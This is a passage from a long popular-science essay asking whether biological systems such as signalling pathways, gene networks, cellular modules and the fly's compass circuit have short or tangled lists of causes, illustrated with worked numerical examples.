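| Only Y | 200 | 20 | 36 |
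| W and Z | 110 | 110 | 184 |

The body could therefore send its strongest signal to the Y cells by releasing ligand 1, to the X cells by releasing ligand 2, or to the W and Z cells by releasing both. If each ligand had its own receptor, adding a second ligand could never weaken the response to the first.

Antebi and colleagues found several of these patterns in mouse mammary cells. BMP4 and BMP10 each activated the cells but partly cancelled each other, as in the first row. The effects of BMP4 and BMP9 added up. Another ligand, GDF5, weakened the effect of BMP4, so the response depended on the ratio between them. The patterns appeared within 20 minutes and persisted when the researchers removed other proteins that regulate BMPs, which suggests competition for receptors is enough to produce the patterns.

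The best evidence for the model is that it predicted results in new conditions. It implied that some cells, like the W and Z cells, should respond most strongly to a balanced mixture, and mouse embryonic stem cells responded this way to BMP4 and BMP9. It also implied that an extra receptor for BMP10 would relieve the competition with BMP4. When the researchers made the mammary cells produce such a receptor, the effects of the two ligands added up instead of cancelling.

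### How many causes a BMP response has

The competition can be described fairly simply, even though many complexes are possible. In *The context-dependent, combinatorial logic of BMP signaling*, Klumpe, Langley and colleagues (2022) tested all 45 pairs of ten ligands at nine ratios. In the mammary cells, the ten fell into five groups whose members were interchangeable. One group was BMP5, BMP6, BMP7 and BMP9, so replacing any of these with another should produce nearly the same response.

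The groups changed in stem cells, which have different receptors. This may explain why BMP9 can replace BMP10 in developing blood vessels but not in the developing heart. A complete list of causes for one tissue can therefore be wrong for another, as Dumont and his colleagues warned about signalling in general.

A BMP response has more causes than pressure does, since it depends on the amounts of several groups of ligands and up to seven kinds of receptor subunit. But these causes all act through the level of active SMAD, just as a flame and friction both raise the pressure of a gas by raising its temperature. If a gene responded only to SMADs, nothing earlier in the pathway would matter once that level was fixed. Few genes are likely to be this simple, because other proteins help determine which genes SMADs can switch on, and BMPs also act by routes that bypass SMADs.

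### Why evolution might favour crosstalk

Su, Murugan and colleagues (2022), in *Ligand-receptor promiscuity enables cellular addressing*, asked how many types of cell two ligands could activate separately. They scored each arrangement by dividing the weakest response in a cell that should respond by the strongest in a cell that shouldn't. For the X cells, Y cells and W and Z cells above, the score is 184/110, or about 1.7. Private receptors reach only about 1.4 for three types of cell, while the best shared system in the paper scored more than 45.

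With the number of receptors that mammals have, two ligands could single out up to eight cell types, though with a score of only 1.5. Random variation in the amounts of individual receptors disrupted that arrangement, but arrangements for fewer cell types withstood it better. In the laboratory, different mixtures of BMP2 and BMP9 activated six combinations of five cell lines. Su and colleagues have not shown that the body uses its ligands this way.

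Simulated evolution suggests that a need for different types of cell could also produce crosstalk further inside the cell. One simulation started with two signals, each with a separate response, and added proteins and links at random. Each type of cell contained a different selection of the proteins, and a change survived only if it increased the number of ways in which cells could respond to the signals. Networks with up to 15 intermediate proteins evolved more than 200 distinct behaviours, compared with about 10 when every random change survived. The routes between different signals and responses also became heavily entangled, sharing on average 61 per cent of their proteins, compared with 12 per cent in the networks that evolved without selection.

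The simulation shows that selection for variety can produce a tangle, but not that it produced the one in human cells. In Quanta Magazine's *Biologists Rethink the Logic Behind Cells’ Molecular Signals*, the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner suggests that the amounts of protein in a cell fluctuate so much that a system of private connections might keep failing, and that loose, overlapping connections may be the only kind that works. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, many of the details may not matter to the result. Heidi Klumpe, who did much of the experimental work on BMPs, says in the same article that evolved systems are "full of details, but a lot of them are irrelevant".

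### Twelve thousand variants for height

Genetics seems to offer even stronger evidence for a tangle. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of many people at millions of places where it commonly varies. A person can carry 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant, and the researchers test whether a trait such as height rises or falls with the number of copies. Because so many tests would produce a lot of false alarms, they usually accept only effects at least about 5.5 times their standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation.

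That requires enormous samples. If σ is the spread of height within each sex, f the frequency of the variant and N the number of people, then

standard error ≈ σ ÷ √(2f(1 − f)N)

Suppose that σ is 6.5 centimetres and that a variant with a frequency of one half adds 1 millimetre per copy. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 0.9 millimetres, almost as large as the effect, so the study can't reliably distinguish the effect from chance. With 5.4 million people, it falls to 0.04 millimetres, and the effect is 25 times the standard error.

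In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues found about 12,000 independent genetic variants associated with height, which together accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in height among people of European ancestry. The variants don't each represent a separate mechanism, because many can act through the same gene. People also inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant often only marks the area where the real cause lies.

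*Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts how the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1918 settled a dispute about how separate genes could produce a trait that varies smoothly. His answer was that if many genes each add or subtract a little, their total varies smoothly. His argument did not establish how many genes a trait involves or how they affect it.

One suggestion is that traits have many causes because they combine several processes. Diabetes, for example, depends on body fat, fats in the blood and the cells that make insulin, each with its own genetics. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* tests this explanation on much simpler traits, such as the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. Many of the variants most strongly associated with urate levels lay near genes with an obvious role, such as genes for proteins that transport urate.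 But thousands of other variants across the genome also contributed, so even a trait with well-understood chemistry has very many genetic causes.

### Core genes and peripheral genes

In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain such long lists. In this model, a trait depends directly on a fairly small set of core genes. Nearly every other gene active in the relevant tissue slightly affects the core genes, because the networks through which cells regulate their genes are so densely connected. There are so many of these peripheral genes that together they can account for most of the inherited differences in the trait between people.

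Suppose, for example, that a trait is the sum of the activities of five core genes, and that variants in or near each core gene give its activity a variance of 1 across the population. (Variance is the square of the typical spread, and the variances of independent causes add up.) Variation in each of 5,000 peripheral genes typically shifts the activity of all five core genes in the same direction by 0.02 units. That shifts the trait by 0.1, which contributes a variance of 0.01. Together, the core genes contribute a variance of 5 and the peripheral genes contribute 50, which is 91 per cent of the total, even though each core gene contributes a hundred times as much variance as each peripheral gene.

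If each peripheral gene pushed some core genes up and others down at random, rather than all in the same direction, the periphery would contribute a variance of only 10, or 67 per cent of the total. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* cites experiments in which core genes responded together when the network was disturbed. It also notes that if the network has modules, a gene's effects may stay mostly within its own pathway and not reach every trait.

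There is good evidence that indirect effects are important. *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* reports that in mice, distant parts of the genome explain most of the differences in gene activity associated with metabolic traits. It suggests that important genes evolved not to depend too heavily on the DNA next to them, because a single mutation could then do great damage.

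If the omnigenic model is right, a trait could have thousands of remote causes and only a few immediate ones. In the example, the activity of the five core genes is enough to predict the trait exactly, without the other 5,000. If each of those 5,000 genes instead directly shifted the trait by 0.1, an association study would produce the same results, but predicting the trait exactly would require the activity of all 5,005 genes. Thousands of small associations are therefore compatible with a few immediate causes but are not evidence for them.

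Critics doubt that the set of core genes is small. Naomi Wray and four other geneticists argued in 2018 that the omnigenic model may underestimate how complex common diseases are, and that a search for core genes should not guide the design of experiments. Patients with the same diagnosis may have become ill in different ways, in which case no small set of genes would be central for all of them. Others question whether core and peripheral genes are sharply divided. *DNA-damage-associated protein co-expression network in cardiomyocytes informs on tolerance to genetic variation* predicts that genes fall along a scale from core to peripheral.

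The word "direct" is also hard to apply to some traits. The genes for haemoglobin are obviously core genes for the amount of haemoglobin in a red blood cell. It is much less obvious which genes act directly on height, because bones grow through a long series of steps and researchers have to choose which step counts as the last.

### Turning down genes one at a time

In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Ota compares association results to a map that shows where a journey starts and ends but none of the roads between. To find the steps in between, biologists can intervene on each gene and watch what happens to the others. In Perturb-seq, they give each cell in a large pool a molecule that turns down one gene. They then read the RNA in every cell, which shows both the gene they turned down and the activity of thousands of others.

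In 2022 Joseph Replogle and colleagues turned down each active gene in a line of human leukaemia cells, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. They used more than 2.5 million cells in all. In 2025 Matthew Aguirre and colleagues reported that only 41 per cent of the interventions they analysed in these data significantly affected any other gene. About 3 per cent of gene pairs showed an effect in at least one direction. These figures include indirect effects, which pass through other genes, so direct connections should be sparser.

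This can be consistent with the omnigenic model, because even a sparse network can spread weak effects to many genes. Suppose each gene directly affects ten others and passes on a fifth of any change. After four steps a change could reach 10,000 genes, but each would shift by only 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent, of the original change. Perturb-seq would miss shifts that small, while an association study of millions of people might still detect their combined effect on a trait. The figure of 3 per cent therefore describes only effects large enough to measure, in one type of cell under one set of conditions.

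Charts in which everything affects everything are wrong, at least for noticeable effects. A biologist may have thousands of ways to change a particular gene's activity by a tenth of a per cent, but only a limited number of ways to change it noticeably.

### From programmes to blood cells

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, combined the leukaemia data with genetic data from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people. They chose red blood cell traits, chiefly the average amount of haemoglobin per cell, because the leukaemia cells resemble the cells that develop into red blood cells. An ordinary association study had found 634 independent signals for that trait.

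The researchers relied mostly on rare variants that completely disable a gene. Inheriting one is in effect a natural experiment on a known gene. The researchers had two numbers for each gene: how much the trait changes in people with a disabled copy, and how much another gene's activity changes when biologists turn the first gene down in the laboratory.

They first looked at HBA1, which codes for part of haemoglobin. If regulators of HBA1 affect the trait by changing HBA1, the two numbers should agree in direction. Across 9,498 genes they tended to agree, and no other gene's regulators showed a stronger relationship with the trait. Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven also seemed to affect HBA1 in the laboratory, all in the expected direction. If the directions were random, all seven would match one time in 128.

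The relationship is statistically very clear (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷), but it needn't be strong. With 9,498 genes, a correlation of only about 0.05 would give that p-value in an ordinary test. Genes affect the trait partly by regulating HBA1, and the other routes may be just as important.

To look for those other routes, Ota and colleagues sorted genes into programmes, groups whose activity tends to rise and fall together. They thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out every individual link from the existing data. They used 60 programmes to describe the activity of thousands of genes. Each programme included unusually many genes with a known role in common. For 55 of the programmes, they also found at least one protein that bound near many of the programme's genes, and turning down the gene for that protein changed the programme's activity.

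They then tested whether disabling the genes in each programme tended to change the trait, and whether the genes that regulate the programme changed the trait in a consistent direction. For haemoglobin per cell, the programme for making haemoglobin passed both tests. Several programmes involved in cell division also stood out, which makes sense because red blood cells have to stop dividing at the right time as they mature.

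A handful of programmes is far fewer than 634 signals, but a single programme would not be enough. Ota and colleagues also studied a second trait, how much red blood cells vary in size. If one programme controlled both traits, every gene that acted through it would change them in the same proportion. Most genes pushed the two traits in opposite directions, but a few, including CAD, pushed both the same way, so there must be at least two routes from genes to these traits.

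Programmes are not always simple controls, either. The genes in the programme for making haemoglobin and the genes that regulate that programme had effects in matching directions. For some other programmes, the directions seemed inconsistent until the researchers examined how the programmes were regulated. The researchers also chose the number 60, based on preliminary analyses.

The results also depended on the type of cell. The leukaemia data explained almost nothing about the counts of two kinds of white blood cell, but they did help explain the level of a growth hormone signal called IGF-1, apparently because genes for cell division work similarly in many tissues. Some programmes may therefore be common to much of the body, while others will need a separate experiment in each tissue.

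A stricter test would show whether a programme is an intermediate cause, as temperature is for pressure. If a few programmes fully determine how much haemoglobin a cell contains, then turning down one of their regulators should not change that amount while something else holds those programmes steady. Perturb-seq changes a gene and lets every programme respond, so it can identify programmes that matter but doesn't show that it has found them all.

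## Whether living systems are built from modules

A programme of genes, such as the one for making haemoglobin, shortens a list of causes only if it is also a module, meaning that the rest of the cell can affect it through only a few routes.

### Rooms, cubicles and watches

No module in a living thing is completely isolated from the rest. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used the example of heat in a building to show which interactions people can safely ignore. He imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones.

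Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 26 and 14 degrees, and the two in room B at 12 and 8. A difference between cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, and a difference between the rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, the cubicles in room A are within 0.2 degrees of each other, but the rooms still differ by more than 9 degrees. After several days the whole building is at 15 degrees.

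Simon called a system like this nearly decomposable. Over a short time, each room behaves almost independently of the other. Over a long time, it depends on the other room only through that room's average temperature. If both cubicles in room A had started at 20 degrees, room B would have warmed up almost exactly as it did. After the first hour, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change. A nearly decomposable system therefore has macroscopic variables, one or more for each module, without needing the disorder of a gas. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) calls it a profound insight to find an intermediate scale like this, at which new units appear and interact only weakly.

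Simon thought such systems were extremely rare among all imaginable systems, yet common in nature. He explained why with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches with 1,000 parts and are repeatedly interrupted by customers' phone calls. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, the watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so a call destroys only the unit Hora is working on.

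Let p be the chance of a call while a watchmaker adds one part. The average number of steps it takes to add n parts in a row without an interruption is

steps = [(1 − p)^(−n) − 1] ÷ p

If p is 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to add 1,000 parts in a row. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each unit and has to complete 111 units, which makes about 1,170 steps. At a minute a step, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours, while Tempus needs more than four years without sleep. That is about 2,000 times as long. (Simon multiplied some rougher averages and got 4,000.)

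The advantage depends a lot on how often the phone rings. If p is 0.001, Tempus needs only about one and a half times as many steps as Hora. The parable also fits the origin of complicated molecules better than it fits later evolution, because every ancestor of a giraffe was already a viable animal. Simon's argument gives a reason why stable parts would come first, but not why evolution would keep them separate for the next billion years.

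### Modules in a cell

In 1999 Leland Hartwell, John Hopfield, Stanislas Leibler and Andrew Murray proposed that cell biologists should study functional modules as a separate level of organisation. They defined a functional module as a discrete entity whose function is separable from those of other modules. They pointed out that a single molecule rarely performs a biological function alone, as haemoglobin does when it carries oxygen, and that most functions come from many kinds of molecule working together.

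Location can separate a module from the rest of the cell, as when a ribosome gathers the reactions for making proteins into one particle. Chemistry can also separate a module. The proteins that carry the mating signal in yeast mix with thousands of others but mostly bind to the right partners. "From Molecular to Modular Cell Biology" also allows a molecule to belong to different modules at different times.

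Several kinds of evidence suggest that modules are real. Biochemists have rebuilt some of them, including the machinery for copying DNA, from purified parts in a test tube. Other researchers have moved the channels and pumps of nerve and muscle cells into cells that do not normally fire, and those cells then produced electrical impulses. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley predicted the shape and speed of a nerve impulse from a few equations, before anyone knew what the channels were made of.

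Each of these successes is strong evidence for one module. They don't show how much of a cell is modular, because researchers could rebuild or transplant only the modules that were separable enough to still work afterward.

### Forty genes that regulate themselves

Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute mapped which transcription factors control which genes in *E. coli*, to look for structure across the whole network. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. In Alon's textbook, the map has 424 genes (or groups of neighbouring genes that the cell reads together) and 519 links.

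If each link pointed to a random gene, it would have a 1 in 424 chance of pointing back to the gene it came from. The expected number of self-links among 519 links is therefore 519/424 = 1.2, with a typical spread of √1.2 = 1.1. The real network has 40, which exceeds the expected number by about 35 times the typical spread. In *Aggregation of topological motifs in the Escherichia coli transcriptional regulatory network*, Dobrin, Beg and colleagues (2004) used the same group's data but counted 59 self-links in addition to the 519 links between different genes. With these counts, the expected number rises only to 1.4, so the excess is even larger.

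Alon's group used the term "network motif" for a pattern that occurs much more often than chance would predict. Most self-regulating genes in the map repress themselves, and this can speed up a cell's response. Suppose a cell needs 100 units of a protein that has a half-life of 40 minutes. If it makes the protein at the constant rate that eventually gives 100 units, it has 50 after 40 minutes. A self-repressing gene can start at five times that rate and slow down as the protein accumulates, so the cell has 50 units after about 6 minutes.

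Another motif is the feed-forward loop, in which factor X switches on factor Y, and X and Y together control gene Z. A random network of this size should contain about 1.2³, or 1.7, of these loops, and the real one contains 42. In many of them, Z needs both X and Y. Suppose Y has a half-life of 40 minutes and Z needs Y to reach half its full level. If a signal activates X for 15 minutes, Y reaches only 23 per cent of its full level and Z stays off. If the signal lasts two hours, Z switches on after 40 minutes. Production of Z stops when the signal stops, because Z also needs X.

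The loop therefore does not respond to brief signals but shuts down without delay. *E. coli* uses such a loop to control the genes for digesting arabinose, a sugar it eats when glucose runs short. In 2003 Alon's group measured the delay in living bacteria and found that it was about 20 minutes when the signal came on and zero when it went off.

Evidence like this changed Wentworth's mind about organisms. His *Book Review* of the textbook argues that evolution can wire any transcription factor to almost any gene, so a network with no underlying order should look random, and this one does not. The counts cover the whole map, though the circuits the textbook describes may be unusually clear ones. The review also mentions that about 300 transcription factors control about 4,500 genes in *E. coli*, so the bacterium coarse-grains its surroundings into about 300 numbers. That is still many more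 than the three numbers that determine the pressure of a gas.

But a motif is not necessarily a module. Dobrin and colleagues found that 41 of the 42 feed-forward loops share genes or links with other loops, and that they merge into six clusters. Another common pattern, in which two factors each control the same two genes, occurs 209 times, and 208 of these merge into two clusters. When they combined all the clusters, nearly everything merged into a single mass, and they could no longer tell the clusters apart. Removing the 250 links in that mass broke the network into 29 small pieces, whereas removing 250 links at random left a large connected core.

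Some clusters matched known functions. One overlapped with the genes for the bacterium's flagella, the rotating tails it swims with, and was fairly isolated. Another, which helps the cell switch between living with and without oxygen, had a similar shape but many more links to the rest of the network. The 42 loops are therefore better evidence that evolution reuses a few designs than that the bacterium is made of 42 separate devices.

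### Nearly a million interactions in yeast

The wiring of a network shows which genes can affect which others, but not what happens to the cell when genes fail. To find that out, biologists can disable genes in pairs. If yeast grows at 80 per cent of the normal rate without gene A and at 70 per cent without gene B, it should grow at 56 per cent without either, provided the two losses have independent effects. The genes have a negative interaction if the double mutant grows much more slowly than expected, and a positive one if it grows faster.

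In *A global interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) report the largest experiment of this kind, which took many years. They made more than 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Genes that yeast cannot live without, which the researchers could only weaken, had five times as many interactions as other genes.

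The nearly one million interactions involve only about 4 per cent of the pairs tested, and a simple arrangement of genes can produce many interactions, so they do not establish that the cell is a tangle. Suppose the cell needs a nutrient that either of two pathways can make, and each pathway needs all ten of its genes. The cell then dies only if it loses at least one gene from each pathway. The experiment will find 10 × 10, or 100, negative interactions, all because the cell needs at least one working pathway.

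Genes in the same pathway also have the same list of partners, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chemistry could identify the two pathways by comparing lists. Costanzo and colleagues compared the lists across the whole map. Genes with very similar lists formed small groups that matched protein complexes and pathways. These belonged to larger groups that matched processes in the cell, and the largest groups matched its compartments. In 2021 the same laboratories retested a sample of 30,000 pairs in 14 growth conditions and found that most interactions did not change.

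The map is good evidence that the cell has functional groups, but the groups aren't necessarily isolated from each other. In the example, all 100 interactions link a gene in one pathway to a gene in the other. Damaging one pathway makes every gene in the other essential. A biologist can describe this effect in a single sentence, which makes the cell much easier to understand, but a description of either pathway has to include it.

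### Why evolution might produce modules

Wentworth's essay *Evolution of Modularity* describes a puzzle. Biologists can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping its receptor circuits, and they can turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating particular genes. But when programmers imitate evolution by making random changes to a design and keeping the best versions, the results are usually a mess with no modules.

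Nadav Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that the difference lies in the goals. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates. Each circuit took four inputs, x, y, z and w, which were either 0 or 1. Populations whose goal was always to answer "yes" when x differs from y and z differs from w evolved tangled circuits. The researchers then switched the goal every 20 generations between this one and answering "yes" when x differs from y or z differs from w.

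The two goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but they share two subgoals, comparing x with y and comparing z with w. The circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison, so after a switch only the few connections between the modules had to change. Modules did not evolve when the researchers switched between goals with no subgoals in common.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied a simpler system in which they could calculate the effect exactly. A small, similar example shows why it occurs. An organism responds to two signals, x and y, with ax + by, and evolution can change a and b. In one environment, both signals are 1 and the best response is 1, so a + b must equal 1. Many pairs satisfy this, including the tangled solution a = b = 0.5. In a second environment, x is 1,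 y is −1 and the best response is still 1, so a − b must also equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 works in both environments, and an organism with those values ignores y.

If the theory is right, bacteria that live in changeable places should be more modular than bacteria that live in stable ones. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* tested this on the networks of chemical reactions in many species and found the expected correlation. But *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) found no clear correlation in newer, more complete maps of these networks. The earlier correlation probably appeared because the older maps were missing so many reactions.

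In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson suggested a cause of modularity that doesn't depend on changing goals. They evolved small neural networks to take eight pixels as input and detect whether there was a certain kind of pattern on the left and another on the right. They selected some populations only for correct answers, and in others they also penalised connections. More than half of the runs with the penalty ended in a network with separate left and right modules, while none of the runs without it did. In the example with a and b, a penalty for each connection would favour a = 1 and b = 0 (or the reverse) over 0.5 and 0.5, even in the first environment alone.

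A penalty on connections is realistic for nerve fibres, which take up space and energy, but less obviously so for gene regulation, where a new connection may need only a short stretch of DNA. In gene regulation, the way mutations work may have a similar effect. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random amount to the strength of a link with mutations that multiply it by a random amount, which is more like what happens in biology. A link of strength 0.01 stays very weak for a long time if mutations multiply it by 0.9 or 1.1, while adding or subtracting 0.1 would make it strong again at once. With multiplying mutations, weak links stayed weak and modules evolved if separate groups of inputs affected separate groups of outputs, but modules did not evolve with adding mutations.

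Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner argue in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* that modules can evolve without goals that change over time if a single organism has to do several things at once. Liver and skin cells share the same genes but need different patterns of gene activity. A network that has to acquire a new pattern without losing an old one does better if the genes whose activity differs between the patterns form a module. Later simulations in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* support this. When networks evolved under selection for a second pattern, their average score on a measure of modularity rose from about −0.2 to about 2.5, and the effect was larger in networks with fewer links.

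Two patterns are not always enough to make networks more modular, however. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites that kept forcing each other to change. The networks did not become more modular under any of the settings tested, even when only half of the genes were involved in the conflict.

These accounts explain modules by some advantage they give or by the mechanics of mutation, but structure can also arise as a side effect of how genomes grow. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists gene duplication among the possible causes. Suppose factor X regulates both itself and gene Z, and a copying error produces a second X. The new copy inherits the same controls and targets, so each X now regulates the other and both regulate Z. If one of the two links between them disappears,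 a feed-forward loop remains, without having been selected for its ability to filter out short signals. In *If our genes are wired like circuits*, Zimmer describes a Dutch model in which genes and the sites that control them duplicated and disappeared at random. The model produced an excess of feed-forward loops much like the one in yeast.

The Dutch result weakens the case for inferring that a common pattern is useful. The measurements on arabinose still show that the loop delays the response there. The result also makes little difference to whether a list of causes is short today, since a module that arose by accident isolates its parts as well as one that evolution favoured. The theories matter more for guessing where modules will be. If Kashtan and Alon are right, for instance, we should expect modules where an organism's needs have changed separately, and a tangle where the same needs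 have always occurred together.

### What a load does to a module

Even a well-separated module may behave differently once something uses its output, just as a shower can weaken when somebody turns on the kitchen tap. Domitilla Del Vecchio, an engineer at MIT, and two colleagues analysed this effect in cells in 2008 and called it retroactivity.

Take a transcription factor that one module makes and another module uses. A molecule of the factor that is sitting on the DNA is no longer free to go elsewhere. Let X be the amount of free factor, let the cell make it at a rate k and remove it at a rate δX, and let there be p binding sites, half of which are full when X equals K. If binding is fast and protects the factor from removal, then

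dX/dt = (k − δX) ÷ (1 + R), where R = pK ÷ (K + X)²

The level at which X settles, k/δ, doesn't depend on the binding sites, but the sites slow X's approach to that level by a factor of 1 + R. With 100 sites, K at 10 and X near 10, R is 2.5, so the first module takes three and a half times as long to respond. A biologist who measured only settled levels would miss this effect of the second module on the first, and would be wrong about how the first responds to signals that change quickly.

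Ilia and Del Vecchio (2022), in *Squaring a Circle*, describe how often engineers fail to assemble new gene circuits from standard parts because a part's behaviour changes with its surroundings. It can depend on the neighbouring DNA, how fast the cell is growing, and how many other genes are competing for the cell's ribosomes. Suppose the cell's own genes need eight shares of the ribosomes and an engineered gene needs one, so it gets a ninth of them. If an engineer adds another gene that needs three shares, the first engineered gene gets only a twelfth, and its output falls by a quarter even though the two genes have no direct connection. The engineer then has to redesign parts that used to work. Ilia and Del Vecchio say that most circuits work as intended only under tightly controlled laboratory conditions.

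Much of this is compatible with Simon's definition. Competition for ribosomes is the kind of aggregate interaction he allowed, because the competing genes affect one another only through the number of ribosomes they leave free. It adds one cause to the list. Similarly, Thévenin's theorem lets electrical engineers use just two numbers, a voltage and an internal resistance, to predict what any network of batteries and resistors will do when someone connects a device to it. A 9-volt source with an internal resistance of 1 ohm delivers 8 volts to an 8-ohm device and 6 volts to a 2-ohm one. Ilia and Del Vecchio would like an equivalent for biology, but expect it to need new mathematics, because engineers often don't know which parts of a cell are connected.

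Evolution has also had far longer than engineers to insulate its modules. One of the examples in Wentworth's review is a type of receptor that both activates and deactivates the same signalling molecule, which seems wasteful. Let N be the number of receptors, b the fraction with something bound to them, and a the fraction of the signalling molecule that is active. If bound receptors activate the molecule and unbound ones deactivate it, the two processes balance when

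αNb(1 − a) = βN(1 − b)a

where α and β are constants. N appears on both sides and cancels, just as the mass of the molecules drops out of the gas law. The cell's response then depends on how much of the outside signal is present and not on how many receptors the cell happens to have made. Failures of engineered circuits are therefore stronger evidence about parts that people have moved to a new setting than about modules in the cells where they evolved.

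### Fins and flippers

A module can exist in one lineage and not in another. A dolphin's flipper and a tuna's front fin have similar shapes, and both help to steer. The flipper contains the bones of a mammal's arm, including the upper arm, forearm, wrist and fingers. The tuna's fin is mostly thin bony rays that fan out from a few small bones at the base, and it has no equivalent of an elbow.

The genes that build fins and flippers overlap more than the bones do. Mice that lack the genes Hoxa13 and Hoxd13 don't grow digits. In 2016 Tetsuya Nakamura, Neil Shubin and colleagues disabled the matching genes in zebrafish, and the fish lost most of their fin rays. So fins and flippers do much the same job and share some genetic controls, but those controls build different parts.

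The job itself has a short list of causes that is the same for both. The sideways or upward force on a fin is

force = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of water, v the animal's speed, S the area of the fin and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. A stiff fin of 0.05 square metres with C at 0.5, moving at 2 metres per second, produces about 50 newtons, whether it has fingers inside it or rays. In this case the few-factor concept describes what the whole fin does in water, and knowing the modules inside is neither necessary nor sufficient to find it. The modules matter again as soon as someone asks how the animal changes the angle.

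### Modules in the wiring and modules in function

A diagram of a circuit's connections is also not enough to determine what the circuit does. In the feed-forward loop for arabinose, Z needs both X and Y. If either were enough, the same three arrows would describe a circuit with the opposite behaviour. Z would switch on immediately and stay on for 40 minutes after the signal stopped, until Y had fallen to half its level. *E. coli* uses a loop like this when it builds its flagella, so that a short gap in the signal does not interrupt construction. To predict how a loop behaves, a biologist has to know how the two factors combine at the gene, which the diagram doesn't show.

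A network can also have modules in what it does but none in how it is wired. In a young fruit-fly embryo, a handful of genes called gap genes divide the body into broad regions, and most of them regulate one another, so the network has no obvious boundaries between parts. In 2019 Berta Verd, Nicholas Monk and Johannes Jaeger studied a model of this network that other researchers had fitted to measurements from real embryos. They found three subcircuits that each accounted for a different part of the pattern. All three had the same arrangement of links and had genes in common with each other, so a method that looked for densely connected groups would have missed them.

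The researchers found the subcircuits only when they followed how gene activity changed over time in each region of the embryo. Different interactions mattered in different regions. A biologist can probably list a few causes for the boundary between two of these regions, but that list will apply only to that boundary. A boundary further along the body will have a different list, drawn from the same few genes.

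## Whether brains divide into parts with separate jobs

The fruit fly's compass, a ring of neurons whose activity follows the direction the fly is facing, is one of the clearest known examples of a brain part with a single job. But when neuroscientists recorded from most regions of the mouse brain during simple decisions, they found signals about movement and reward nearly everywhere. Whether brains are tangled depends largely on whether these signals also act as causes in most of the regions where they appear.

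### The compass in a fly

The branches of the fly's compass neurons fill a doughnut-shaped region near the middle of its brain, with each neuron in its own wedge. The active neurons form a single bump about a quarter of the ring wide, which moves around the ring as the fly turns. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite one another, and every neuron helps to inhibit the whole ring. Theorists had proposed a circuit like this, called a ring attractor, decades earlier. The neurons in the bump keep each other active while the inhibition prevents a second bump, so the ring holds one direction, even in the dark.

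The bump's position has only a few causes. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* describes two kinds of input, one from landmarks and one from the fly's own movement. The movement input works through neurons that receive signals from one place on the ring and send them back to a place slightly further round. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* explains how a turn can move the bump in this way. The bump's position also depends on the connections from the landmark neurons, which determine which place on the ring stands for which direction.

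Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested whether these neurons hold the direction or copy it from elsewhere. They used flies whose compass neurons glowed when active and could be switched on with a laser. When they aimed the laser at one part of the ring, a new bump formed there and the old one faded. After they turned the laser off, the new bump stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighbouring positions. If the neurons had been copying another compass, the old bump should have come back.

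Moving the bump did not significantly change what these flies did, but they were flying while fixed in place. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) moved the bump in flies walking on a floating ball. The flies typically soon turned in the direction that would correct the false error, and in 40 per cent of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

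A fly needs a goal as well as a compass in order to steer. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, studied three groups of neurons that link the ring to the circuits for walking. Each receives a copy of the heading, shifted by about 120 degrees from the others. In a simplified version, let e be the angle by which the fly points to the left of its goal. One group drives right turns with strength cos(e − 60°) and another drives left turns with strength cos(e + 60°), so the net push to the right is

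cos(e − 60°) − cos(e + 60°) = 1.73 sin e

This value is zero when the fly faces its goal and 0.87 when it points 30 degrees to the left. It is also zero when the fly faces directly away, but the third group is most active then and strengthens any turn that begins. The only causes of this part of steering are the fly's heading and its goal.

### Finding the ring in the wiring

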